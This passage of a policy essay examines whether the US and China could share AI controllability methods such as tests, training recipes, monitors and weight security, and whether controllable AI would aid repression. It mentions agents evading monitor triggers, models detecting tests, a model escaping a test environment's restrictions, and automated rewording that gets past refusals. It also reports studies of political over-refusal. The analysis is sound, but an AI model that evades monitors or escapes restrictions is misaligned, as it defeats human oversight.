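A government that had ordered a cyberattack could also use the channel to claim that a company's AI agents had escaped from a test. No government could plausibly explain a volley of missiles as an accident of this kind, but the Hugging Face accident makes the excuse believable for a cyberattack, and each real accident makes it more so. The claim would also be hard to check. In 1967 Moscow could check Johnson's explanation of his aircraft movements because Soviet ships were watching the American fleet, but Chinese officials cannot observe OpenAI's computers in the same way.

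The AI case is easier in two respects. First, a victim usually has hours or days to ask questions before it must respond, so a channel could be more useful after an AI accident than the hotline would have been after an accidental launch. This would not hold if agents disabled a warning system or a power grid during a military crisis. Second, AI agents may leave records of what they did and of some of their reasoning. METR used records like these to judge the agents' motives, and they are better evidence of an accident than a burnt-out circuit in a missile silo.

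However, someone would have to show those records to China. They belong to the company and contain details of how its models work, and a suspicious reader would ask whether anyone had edited them. An independent evaluator could examine the originals and report only its conclusions, as METR did in August, but China would have to trust an American organization that works with American labs.

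## What sharing AI controllability methods would involve

Sharing controllability methods would go further than the AI incident channel, because one country would help the other's engineers prevent incidents. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that every government has a reason to spread such methods, because no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system. Their precedent is what American officials told the Soviet Union about permissive action links (PALs). The argument is strong for a disaster that would cross borders but weaker for smaller failures, since a government may not mind if its rival's military software works badly.

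### The main families of method

Developers test a model for dangerous behaviour before releasing it. Some tests measure what it can do when asked, such as breaking into a practice network. Others give it an ordinary job with an opportunity to break a rule, and record whether it does. To share a test, a developer has to hand over the tasks, the software they run in and the scoring rules. A paper can explain how to build such tests, but publishing the tasks themselves may make them unreliable, because a model trained on them can pass without being any safer. A test can also help someone build the ability it measures. RAND points out that an engineer could use a test of hacking skill to train a model to hack.

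Developers rely on training to get a model to follow instructions at all. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model to predict what people will prefer, then adjust the main model until its answers score highly with the second. They can teach a model to accept shutdown in a similar way, by telling it to stop halfway through a job and rewarding it when it does. The basic method has been public for years, but papers leave out most of the data and many of the settings that engineers found by trial and error. Training probably raises capability more directly than any other family of controllability methods, because a model that does what people ask is more useful for almost everything.

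Interpretability researchers try to understand a model's internal workings. A model converts text into long lists of numbers, and the researchers look for patterns in them that go with particular ideas, such as one that appears when the model's output contradicts information it has learned. If they find such a pattern, they can monitor the model for it. Much of this work is public, along with code and models that anyone can use to try it, so a paper is often enough to convey a technique. The effect on capability is less direct. According to RAND, discoveries in this field have in a few cases inspired changes to the basic design of AI models that made them more efficient but no safer. Such efficiency gains would help Chinese developers in particular, because American export controls limit their supply of advanced chips.

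A monitor, often another AI model, reads an AI agent's actions and sometimes its written reasoning, and alerts a person or blocks the action if something looks wrong. A company can publish the general design, but the exact triggers are more sensitive because anyone who knows them, including the agent, can avoid setting them off. Monitoring does not make a model more capable, but a company that can catch its agents' mistakes may trust them with more work.

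A model's weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Companies protect them with encryption, special hardware and limits on access to the computers that store them. Of all the families of methods, this one is closest in purpose to a PAL, since it keeps a working system away from unauthorized people. The principles can be public while each company keeps its own keys secret, as with the hotline's cipher machines. Protecting the weights doesn't make the model more capable. But a government that helped its rival protect them would also make the rival's models harder for its own spies to steal.

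Verification methods let outsiders check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. It is hard to confirm the claim without revealing anything else. American and Soviet scientists faced a similar problem when they measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988. A paper can describe a verification method, but each side would want to examine the equipment, and probably help build it, before trusting the result.

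### How researchers rate the risks

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, ask four questions about each area of possible cooperation:

- Could it make the world's most advanced AI more capable?
- Could it help the rival more than oneself?
- Could it expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's computer networks?
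- Could it give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor?

They apply these questions to four areas and rate the risks as follows.

| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Allows harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
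| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols, meaning written procedures and standards, score best because they mostly record what both sides already know. One example is an agreed definition of an AI incident, which the planned US–China channel still lacks. Another is a common standard for protecting model weights, which each company would meet using its own secret methods. The main danger is that governments use the process to favour their own companies.

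Verification is also well suited to cooperation between rivals, because the two sides can decide in advance which claims to check. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries photographed each other's territory from the air with sensors of an agreed resolution. But an inspector in a data centre might learn how its owners guard it, and a partner who helped design the checks might add a hidden way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in public and paying people who find flaws in them.

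Evaluations, or tests, are riskier to share partly because testers use prompts and other tricks to draw out a model's best performance, and the same tricks can improve a product. Testers found, for instance, that models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and some developers have since built that instruction into their systems. Tests for biological or nuclear weapons skills, unlike tests for false or biased answers, may also contain expert knowledge that neither country wants to give away.

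Infrastructure means shared tools, including computers. It scores worst because a partner can use a computer cluster for almost anything. Some infrastructure is much safer, such as Inspect, the British government's software for running tests, which several countries' safety institutes have already used in a joint exercise. Bucknall and colleagues also include monitoring systems in this category, and think rivals could compare how well different monitors work without the risks of testing each other's models directly.

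They do not rate training or interpretability, but they mention RLHF as a safety technique that also improves performance, so training would probably do badly on their first two questions. The ratings are judgements about the risks of cooperation only, and do not measure its benefits. Protocols are safe to share largely because they contain little that is new, which also limits how much they can help. McNaughton's general description of PALs in 1962 had the same limitation.

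RAND suggests that American and Chinese experts discuss four topics instead of technical work: how to manage risks, where to set "red lines" for dangerous capabilities, how to run a government safety institute and how to report incidents. The United States might learn more about incident reporting than it would teach, since all three Chinese AI regulations in force when RAND wrote, in January 2025, required some form of it.

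RAND accepts that China's researchers are good enough to find most of the technical methods themselves, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress becomes very fast. That is true, but fast progress also strengthens the case for sharing. If AI systems become much more powerful within a few months, a Chinese lab that is a few months behind on safety could be running a powerful system it cannot control.

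### Handing over a test suite

Suppose an American institute has 500 tests of whether an AI agent will break rules to finish a job. In one test, the agent could finish sooner by switching off the log that records its actions. The institute decides to share the tests with a Chinese lab.

1. The Americans remove anything that describes a real weakness in a real network. They hold back 100 tests and send the other 400, with the software to run and score them.
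2. Chinese engineers read the code to make sure it contains no hidden features. They run it on their own computers, so the Americans learn nothing about the model.
3. The model breaks the rules in 60 of the 400 tests, or 15 percent. The lab now knows it has a problem, but not how to fix it.
4. The lab trains the model further, and it now breaks the rules in only 4 of the 400.
5. The lab lets the Americans send the 100 unseen tests to the model over the internet. The model breaks the rules in 15 of them, the same rate as before. It has learned the tests and not the rules.

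The Americans showed the Chinese lab how they look for rule-breaking and received one number in return. The lab could have used the tests without sharing its results, but it might then have believed that the model was safe. The Americans can use the unseen tests only once, because the lab can record them as they arrive. The lab could also train a model to break rules more often, though it would need little or no American help to do so.

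### Handing over a training recipe

Now suppose an American company shares its method for making a model accept shutdown.

1. The company writes down its examples, its instructions to the people who compare answers, the order of the training stages and the settings for each. The shutdown lessons are only one part of this.
2. Chinese engineers apply the recipe to their own model, which differs in size and design. The model now stops when told to, but it also gives up on difficult jobs.
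3. They ask what went wrong. To answer, the Americans need to see records of the Chinese training, and they have to explain which of their own early attempts failed in the same way.
4. After several weeks the model stops when told and otherwise finishes its work. It also follows long, complicated instructions better than it did before, because the rest of the recipe taught it to.

By this point each side knows a good deal about the other's models, and the Chinese lab has a better product, which both banks and armies could use. The Americans might limit these effects by sharing only the shutdown lessons, but those may not work well without the rest of the training. Or they could offer only "negative guidance", as American scientists did with France. That would protect the American lab's training methods, but the Chinese lab would have to reveal its own.

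### What Ding's theory predicts

In Ding's terms, definitions, standards and many tests are simple technologies, because the recipient can use them without help. Training recipes are complex, as are monitoring systems and interpretability tools that engineers must adapt to one company's models. Sharing these would require trust between the engineers. The theory therefore predicts that the United States and China could exchange tests fairly soon, but training recipes only after much longer contact.

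Some of the safest cooperation may be hard to start. Bucknall and colleagues rate verification as low-risk, but engineers from both sides would have to design the equipment together and agree on what it could reveal. The 1988 measurements took months of such work, even though the scientists were checking only the size of an explosion.

American and Chinese AI researchers already have plenty of contact. Bucknall and colleagues report that Americans and Chinese write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common country of Americans' foreign co-authors, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. But this contact is mainly between academics, while companies hold the best methods. Years of visits between American and Chinese nuclear scientists also failed to persuade Washington to give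 China PALs.

Trust may matter less for sharing software than it did for sharing nuclear locks. A drawing of a lock omits much of what its designers know, while working code includes many of those details. Engineers can learn from the code by running it, changing it and observing the results, without ever meeting the people who wrote it. However, they cannot learn this way why the designers rejected other approaches, which is often what they most need to know when the code fails on a different model.

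### Where the comparison with PALs breaks down

A well-made PAL works nearly every time, but AI methods are much less reliable. Developers reward a model for its behaviour but, as Rendall and colleagues explain, mostly do not know the reasons for that behaviour, so the model may act differently in a new situation. Oversight may also be getting harder, because the most advanced models can often detect tests and sometimes change their behaviour in response. A state that shared a weak method could give its rival false confidence.

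Early permissive action links (PALs) were worth having even though a skilled technician could bypass them. Imperfect tests of AI models are likewise worth sharing, because a test that finds one real fault is useful even if it misses others. The comparison is weaker for training methods, because one that only appears to work may lead a lab to release a dangerous model. For now, the most helpful thing to share may be a frank list of the methods that failed.

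The US government controlled its nuclear locks and could decide for itself whether to describe them. But private companies developed many of the best AI controllability methods, and they compete with Chinese companies for customers. The government would have to persuade, pay or force the developers to share their methods.

But companies also have reasons to cooperate. A serious accident at one could turn the public against all of them, and many have already made public promises about safety. Bucknall and colleagues cite two sets of voluntary commitments. One came from a Chinese government think tank, and 17 companies signed it in the first round. Companies from several countries made the other at a summit in Seoul in 2024. A company would probably share its incident procedures or tests long before its training methods, because customers pay for what the training produces.

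Software is also far easier to copy than a lock. Engineers had to fit each PAL to a particular type of weapon, whereas a lab can easily send a program to thousands of others and cannot get it back. This is an advantage when a method only makes AI safer. Rendall and colleagues think that if one state learned how to make AI reliably pursue its makers' goals and shared the solution, others would probably adopt it. But a lab has good reason not to send out a test that contains instructions for making a virus, because recipients could easily copy it.

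Sceptics may doubt that much is left to share, since so much is already public. Secrets also leak. Hatz describes a study by the philosopher Toby Ord of how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project. Ord concluded that the key ideas behind powerful AI would escape even a laboratory guarded as closely as Los Alamos. If so, official sharing would give away little, but it might not add much either.

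The nuclear case suggests that sharing methods that are already public could still help, since McNaughton's speech gave official backing to an idea that was already in print. Researchers have published too many papers on controlling AI for a Chinese lab to try everything in them. A leading American company could save the lab a lot of time by saying which methods it uses and which it abandoned. This information might fit on a single page, but the company would probably consider it a trade secret.

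The most serious difference is that better control methods may lead a rival to use AI sooner and more widely. RAND warns that sharing "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organizations drive "faster and more dangerously". They might put a somewhat safer but still unreliable system in charge of weapons, where a mistake could start a crisis. Hatz describes a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety can increase total risk because developers respond by deploying less mature systems sooner.

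For example, suppose a shared method cuts a system's yearly chance of serious failure from one in 1,000 to one in 4,000. If China then uses ten times as many systems, it should expect two and a half times as many serious failures as before, but only half as many if it doubles the number of systems.

The similar worry about PALs was more serious for Pakistan than for the Soviet Union. It is more serious still for AI, because unreliability is one of the main reasons companies and armies hold back from using it. But competition is already pushing both countries to use AI widely, so a shared method would cause only part of any increase in use. The danger also varies greatly between families of methods. Protecting weights or checking how much computing power a company used gives little reason to deploy a model faster, while better training gives a strong one. RAND acknowledges that even non-technical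 advice could encourage deployment somewhat.

### Export rules in China and the United States

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and science ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of export bans and restrictions. The public could comment until 15 November. Since the day the draft was published, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before they sell or license a listed technology abroad.

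According to Xinhua, the commerce ministry wants to keep AI under human control and dangerous tools away from "non-state actors", close to what Bessent said he wanted from the talks with China. Beijing also wants to stop Chinese technology from leaving through company sales. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, connects the draft to Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company that moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta. In April 2026, Chinese authorities ordered the parties to cancel the sale.

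The draft is aimed at models, agents and computing clusters, but it would also cover some controllability methods. It restricts the core technology of a large model if training it took at least 10²⁶ operations, it has at least 2 trillion parameters (weights), or it ranks among the ten most capable in the world. A training recipe for such a model would probably count as core technology. The draft could also cover tests of hacking skill, since it bans the export of AI technology for generating malicious code and restricts technology that helps find software flaws. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban the export of agents that serve national defence or core government work, which are among the systems whose failure would worry Washington most.

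The exceptions allow a good deal of sharing. The rules do not apply to technology that is already public, and Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that companies will get automatic licences to publish models. Xinhua lists automatic licences for work on international standards and for joint research that uses foreign resources, so the draft would barely hinder cooperation on protocols. Yuyuan Tantian says two leading developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, have already registered and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licensing.

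Chinese companies can also let foreigners use a restricted model over the internet, which does not legally count as exporting it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) contrasts this with installing the model abroad, which the draft does cover. American testers could therefore send their unseen tests to a Chinese model, as in the example above, without the lab needing an export licence.

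American law has no general ban on sharing AI safety methods, but several rules could restrict it. Bucknall and colleagues note that universities expect researchers to check foreign partners against sanctions lists and to consult the Commerce Department's list of controlled items, which includes some encryption software. The controls on encryption could affect tools for protecting model weights. Explaining a controlled technology to a foreign engineer can count as an export even if they talk in California. A test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon might contain information that must be kept secret under the Atomic Energy Act.

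In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled exports of chips and the weights of some advanced models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. American export law generally does not apply to information that is already public, so an American company that wants to help a Chinese lab may find it legally easier to publish a method than to share it with that lab privately. Publishing works well for a method of teaching models to accept shutdown, but not for a test that criminals could use.

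## Would controllable AI strengthen repression?

If American engineers help a Chinese lab make its AI agents stop when told to, the agents are less likely to cause an accident abroad. They may also become more useful to the Chinese police. The objection to helping has four premises:

1. A ruler relies on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse his orders.
2. AI can replace some of these people.
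3. AI that reliably obeys will not refuse, so using it in their place removes a check on the ruler.
4. Foreign help with controllability methods would make the ruler's AI obey more reliably.

PALs raised a milder form of this problem. China requested these locks after the Tiananmen crackdown, and they would have secured its nuclear weapons for the leaders who had ordered the crackdown. The problem was milder because governments do not use nuclear weapons to police their citizens, and they still need people to operate a locked warhead.

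### How much rulers depend on obedience

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could slowly lose influence to AI, describes two ways security forces restrain a government. They can refuse particular orders, and they can overthrow the government or stand aside while others do. Soviet leaders worried enough about this to have political officers and the KGB watch the army. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warns that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to what those people will do, but that AI-enabled autocracies "would not have such limits."

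Soldiers who refuse orders often fail to stop repression. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the Chinese army's best units, refused to lead it into Beijing against the protesters. He went to prison, and the army cleared Tiananmen Square under other commanders.

Refusal is a stronger check when an order needs many people. Suppose a crackdown needs 50 commanders to cooperate, each has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that all 50 obey is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. If AI replaces 40 of them and works as intended, the chance that the other ten obey is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. The real effect would be smaller, because governments can replace one stubborn general, as China did, and officers watch each other before deciding, but a ruler could still make obedience much more likely without replacing everyone.

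### What AI can take over

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, April 2025) said that replacing soldiers entirely would take AI far more advanced than any that then existed. But much of repression is office work, which is easier to automate. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a review of research on authoritarian rule, notes that rulers often manipulate information because it costs less than open violence, and use threats and harassment to stop opposition early. China's national plan for spreading AI through the economy and government already includes public safety and law enforcement.

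In March 2026, the political economist Andrew Hall tested whether AI models would help with repression. For *The Dictatorship Eval*, he gave five models 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian governments. The Chinese model, from DeepSeek, complied with nearly 80 percent of the direct requests. For example, it designed a "Civic Responsibility Score" that punished people for joining unauthorized protests. The American model Grok complied with half of the direct requests, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resisted all of them.

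But when Hall asked for a routine change to a program whose code showed that it was for repression, all five models complied almost every time. Hall used AI models to score the answers and had not yet checked a sample against human judges, but scoring errors could not easily explain such a large gap between direct requests and these routine ones. A government that wants to build a surveillance system can evidently get help from any of these models by asking for routine changes such as bug fixes.

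The third premise needs a qualification, because unreliable AI is a poor substitute for a soldier's conscience. A faulty surveillance program may send an innocent person to prison as easily as it overlooks a dissident. A soldier's conscience stops being a check once the ruler replaces the soldier, whether or not the replacement works well. Controllability still matters, because a ruler is unlikely to give a soldier's job to a machine he cannot trust.

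Autocrats may have particular reason to distrust AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because the police cannot frighten an AI agent with a charge of sedition and the agent feels no loyalty to the regime. If this is right, foreign help in making AI controllable would fix a weakness that might otherwise have constrained the regime.

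### Political rules for Chinese models

China's government already requires companies to control their models' political output. Rules from summer 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid it to produce content that incites subversion, promotes separatism or harms the nation's image. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

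The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has audited models to see how often they respond "appropriately" to politically sensitive questions. During a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that companies had strengthened their filters and that one had stopped using questionable sources of training data.

For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, generally in 100 separate conversations each. Many questions concerned events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, or the subjects of Wikipedia pages that China had blocked.

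When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10 and 60 percent of the time, and the American models less than 3 percent. Some of the Chinese models' answers were also false. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese nuclear weapons scientist.

The gap between the two groups was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology cannot fully explain the gap on the sensitive ones. The Chinese model with the fewest refusals was released before the 2023 rules took effect. This suggests the rules mattered, but it is only one model, and Pan and Xu say their study cannot prove the cause.

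### Petitions in Beijing and in Washington

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, looked more closely at which requests models refuse. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and gave them to ten models. Each request came in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government, so the same petition might be set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place.

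| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86% refused | 24% refused | 29% refused |
| Four American models | 23% refused | 0% refused | 0.3% refused |

The Chinese models also refused 60 percent of requests for help with mobilizing people, compared with 33 percent of requests that only expressed a view. They even refused 54 percent of requests to mobilize people in support of the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors left up much criticism but removed posts that could mobilize people.

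The results are less clear-cut in Chinese. The gap between China and the foreign democracy shrank from about 62 percentage points to 20, partly because the models often steered the user towards official channels without openly refusing. The American models were also more cautious about China, though no Chinese law required them to be. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found a similar pattern across many countries, with models refusing an average of 34 percent of requests for critical material about restrictive states and 14 percent about permissive ones. State orders are therefore probably not the only reason models are cautious, but they are the most likely reason Chinese models are so much more cautious.

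### The same training for safety and censorship

The methods that teach a model to refuse dangerous requests can also teach it to refuse political ones. An engineer collects examples of forbidden requests and rewards the model for refusing them. The same software and procedure work whether the examples are requests for help with nerve gas or with petitions.

Chinese censorship still has faults that better methods could fix. When Liu and colleagues used an automated search to reword requests that Chinese models had refused in English, the models complied 74.5 percent of the time. Anthropic's and Google's models were much harder to get around. These preliminary results suggest that American companies know something about making refusals robust. If they shared that knowledge to keep terrorists from getting help with a virus, Chinese companies could also use it to make their models refuse students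 who want help with a protest.

The censorship is also imprecise. The Chinese models refused 42 percent of requests that criticized the government without trying to organize anyone. Yet when Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify such requests, three of the four correctly identified 95 percent of them as not trying to organize anyone. More precise training would let the government block organizing while leaving more room for complaints, from which officials can learn what is going wrong. Chinese users could then say more, but the censorship would serve the regime better.

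Ordinary safety training can also favour those in power without anyone intending it. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) found that safety-trained models routinely refuse to help people get around rules, even when the rules are deeply unjust or come from an illegitimate authority. A ruler would benefit from a model that readily fixes a surveillance system's code but refuses to help people avoid the surveillance.

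Developers can also teach models to refuse, as the companies whose models resisted Hall's direct requests seem to have done. But a lab that is given a training recipe can keep the parts it wants and delete the rest, and a Chinese lab would have little reason to keep examples that teach its model to refuse the police.

### Why Beijing wants control

Chinese officials worry that AI could escape human control and that it could weaken the Communist Party. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the first concern to an official safety framework from September 2024, which said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. Guidelines from May 2026 tell developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour and say that users should keep the final decision.

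On 13 September 2026, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay that listed six main risks from AI, including one to the security of the political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026), a translation of the essay with commentary, gives the example of AI that cheaply produces huge amounts of persuasive, human-sounding text, which could threaten the Party's hold on power.

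*La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026), a French commentary on the essay, concludes that the Party worries mostly about its control of politics. This probably overstates the point, since Chinese regulators had been planning for runaway AI for two years. But worries about political control and runaway AI are hard to separate. A Chinese regulator may consider an agent out of control whether it deletes a hospital's files or writes a banned leaflet, and the same methods would help to stop both.

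### What the regime would have without help

Supporters of sharing reply that China would develop or copy the methods anyway. This is the fungibility question again, because foreign help adds to repression only what the regime would not otherwise have had. Much of what it needs is already available. The basic training method is public, and Chinese models already refuse most requests for help with political organizing in China. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes a Chinese counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab has also published a plan for managing risks and tests of advanced models.

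The argument that China would soon have a method for controlling AI anyway can also weaken the case for sharing it. If that is true, sharing the method would do little to strengthen repression, but equally little to prevent accidents.

The Chinese regime may want censorship more than safety. The regulator enforces political censorship as a legal duty, while many of the safety promises are voluntary. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of Chinese safety commitments, and that no Chinese company had fulfilled the promises it made at the Seoul summit. Suppose a lab working alone would need three months to make its censorship hard to evade, because the regulator demands it, but two years to make its agents stop reliably. A shared method that did both would bring better censorship three months sooner and better safety two years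 sooner. Nunn-Lugar aid likewise made the most difference where Russia would have spent the least on its own.

This is a good argument for sharing, but it has two weaknesses. Agents that stop reliably are also useful to the police, who would get them two years early. And if Americans solve a lab's shutdown problem, the engineers who were working on it can move to political filtering. The argument will also be weaker if China enforces its new rules on agents as strictly as it enforces censorship.

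Supporters also point out that an uncontrolled system would endanger everyone, including the Chinese population. This danger is plausible, since in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment. An escaped system that could attack power grids worldwide would be worse for Chinese citizens than somewhat more efficient censorship.

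But this reasoning covers only the most powerful systems. When a Chinese police force's face-recognition software fails, the harm stays mostly inside China, and the United States has no safety reason to fix it. Repression is also not always the smaller danger. Davidson and colleagues argue that a ruler who had replaced even his closest allies with loyal AI could stay in power indefinitely. If that is possible, perfectly obedient AI could also cause a lasting catastrophe, and the choice depends on whether obedient or uncontrolled AI is more likely to cause one.

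### Which methods would help a ruler most

A helper can choose which methods to share, and some families of method would add much more to repression than others. Nobody has measured these differences, so the ranking below, from most to least useful to a repressive ruler, is a judgement.

| Method | Use to a ruler against his people |
|---|---|
| Training | High: makes AI police and officials obey, and makes censorship harder to evade |
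| Monitoring | Fairly high: lets the state trust agents with more work, and similar tools can read citizens' messages |
| Interpretability | Moderate and uncertain: might let engineers find and suppress political ideas inside a model |
| Tests | Low: a regulator can adapt them to check political answers, but China already has such tests |
| Weight security | Low: keeps critics from copying or exposing a state model, but mainly stops thieves |
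| Incident reports and shared definitions | Very low, if they leave out political content |
| Verification | Very low: mainly shows outsiders what a developer has done |

The methods at the bottom are also mostly those that Bucknall and colleagues thought strategically safest to share. The objection is therefore strong against sharing training methods, but weak against the kinds of cooperation the United States and China are most likely to try first.

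Even incident reports could aid repression. Chen's essay treats political persuasion by AI as a security risk, and the Chinese text on the new channel refers broadly to "AI-related incidents". Beijing could use the channel to ask Washington to stop Chinese exiles in California from using AI to write leaflets. The two governments could avoid this by defining an incident as something an AI system does without permission, such as breaking into a computer, and excluding what people use it to say.

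### The Party, its leader and the law

Whether controllable AI strengthens repression also depends on whom it obeys. Suppose the Chinese police use AI agents to plan and carry out arrests. Engineers could train the agents to obey the top leader alone, to act only when several senior officials approve, or to refuse to arrest anyone without a court's permission, whoever gives the order. The training method would be much the same in each case.

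AI agents that obeyed only the leader would be the most dangerous. They could arrest his rivals in the Chinese Communist Party as easily as they arrested protesters, so the people best placed to restrain him would lose the power to do so. Requiring several approvals would protect the Party's other leaders from him, just as Soviet procedures probably kept the General Secretary from launching missiles alone, but it would do little for a protester they all wanted in prison. Requiring a court's permission would protect ordinary people only if the court could refuse, and Chinese courts answer to the Party.

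A leader who replaces his generals with AI still depends on others. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) points out that rulers both need and fear their armies and police, and that AI makes them depend on AI agents and the companies that provide them. An engineer could secretly make the agents loyal to someone else. Methods for detecting hidden loyalties would therefore help a dictator, but they would also let his colleagues check whether the police agents secretly answered to him.

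Davidson and colleagues want governments to ensure that no single person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup. An American institute could reasonably share methods for requiring several people's approval, much as American scientists reportedly showed their Soviet counterparts a film about the two-man rule. Senior Chinese officials would have a personal reason to adopt these methods. But a leader powerful enough to need such limits might also be powerful enough to refuse them.

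### Could conditions on the help work?

The United States could offer its methods for controlling AI only to governments that respect human rights. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* describes a related idea, in which democracies use the benefits of AI to persuade autocracies to stop competing with them. Nunn-Lugar had a human-rights condition, but Washington kept certifying Russia during the first Chechen war because it wanted the weapons work to continue. Washington would have the same reason to overlook abuses if it feared a Chinese AI accident.

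A condition on AI methods would be even harder to enforce. American auditors could at least look for a donated crane, but they would have no way to find out whether a ministry had used a training recipe for censorship. The United States also couldn't take the recipe back. It could only withhold later updates and advice, and doing so would matter most for complex methods that engineers have to adapt together.

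Human-rights terms could also lead Beijing to reject cooperation altogether. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, argue that Washington should reassure Chinese leaders that it does not intend to destabilize their rule, and that cooperation may be easier if the two sides set aside disputes over values. Chen's essay suggests they are right about what Beijing fears. But their approach does not answer the objection, so if the American government followed it, it would have to limit the harm by choosing carefully which methods to share.

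A narrower condition might be easier to accept. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that countries should insist that their adversaries keep people in control of military systems. China's own guidelines already say that users should have the final decision over what an agent does. In return for help, the United States could ask that a named official approve each arrest or use of force that an AI system proposes. Americans could rarely check this, and most officials would approve whatever the system proposed, but someone could still refuse.
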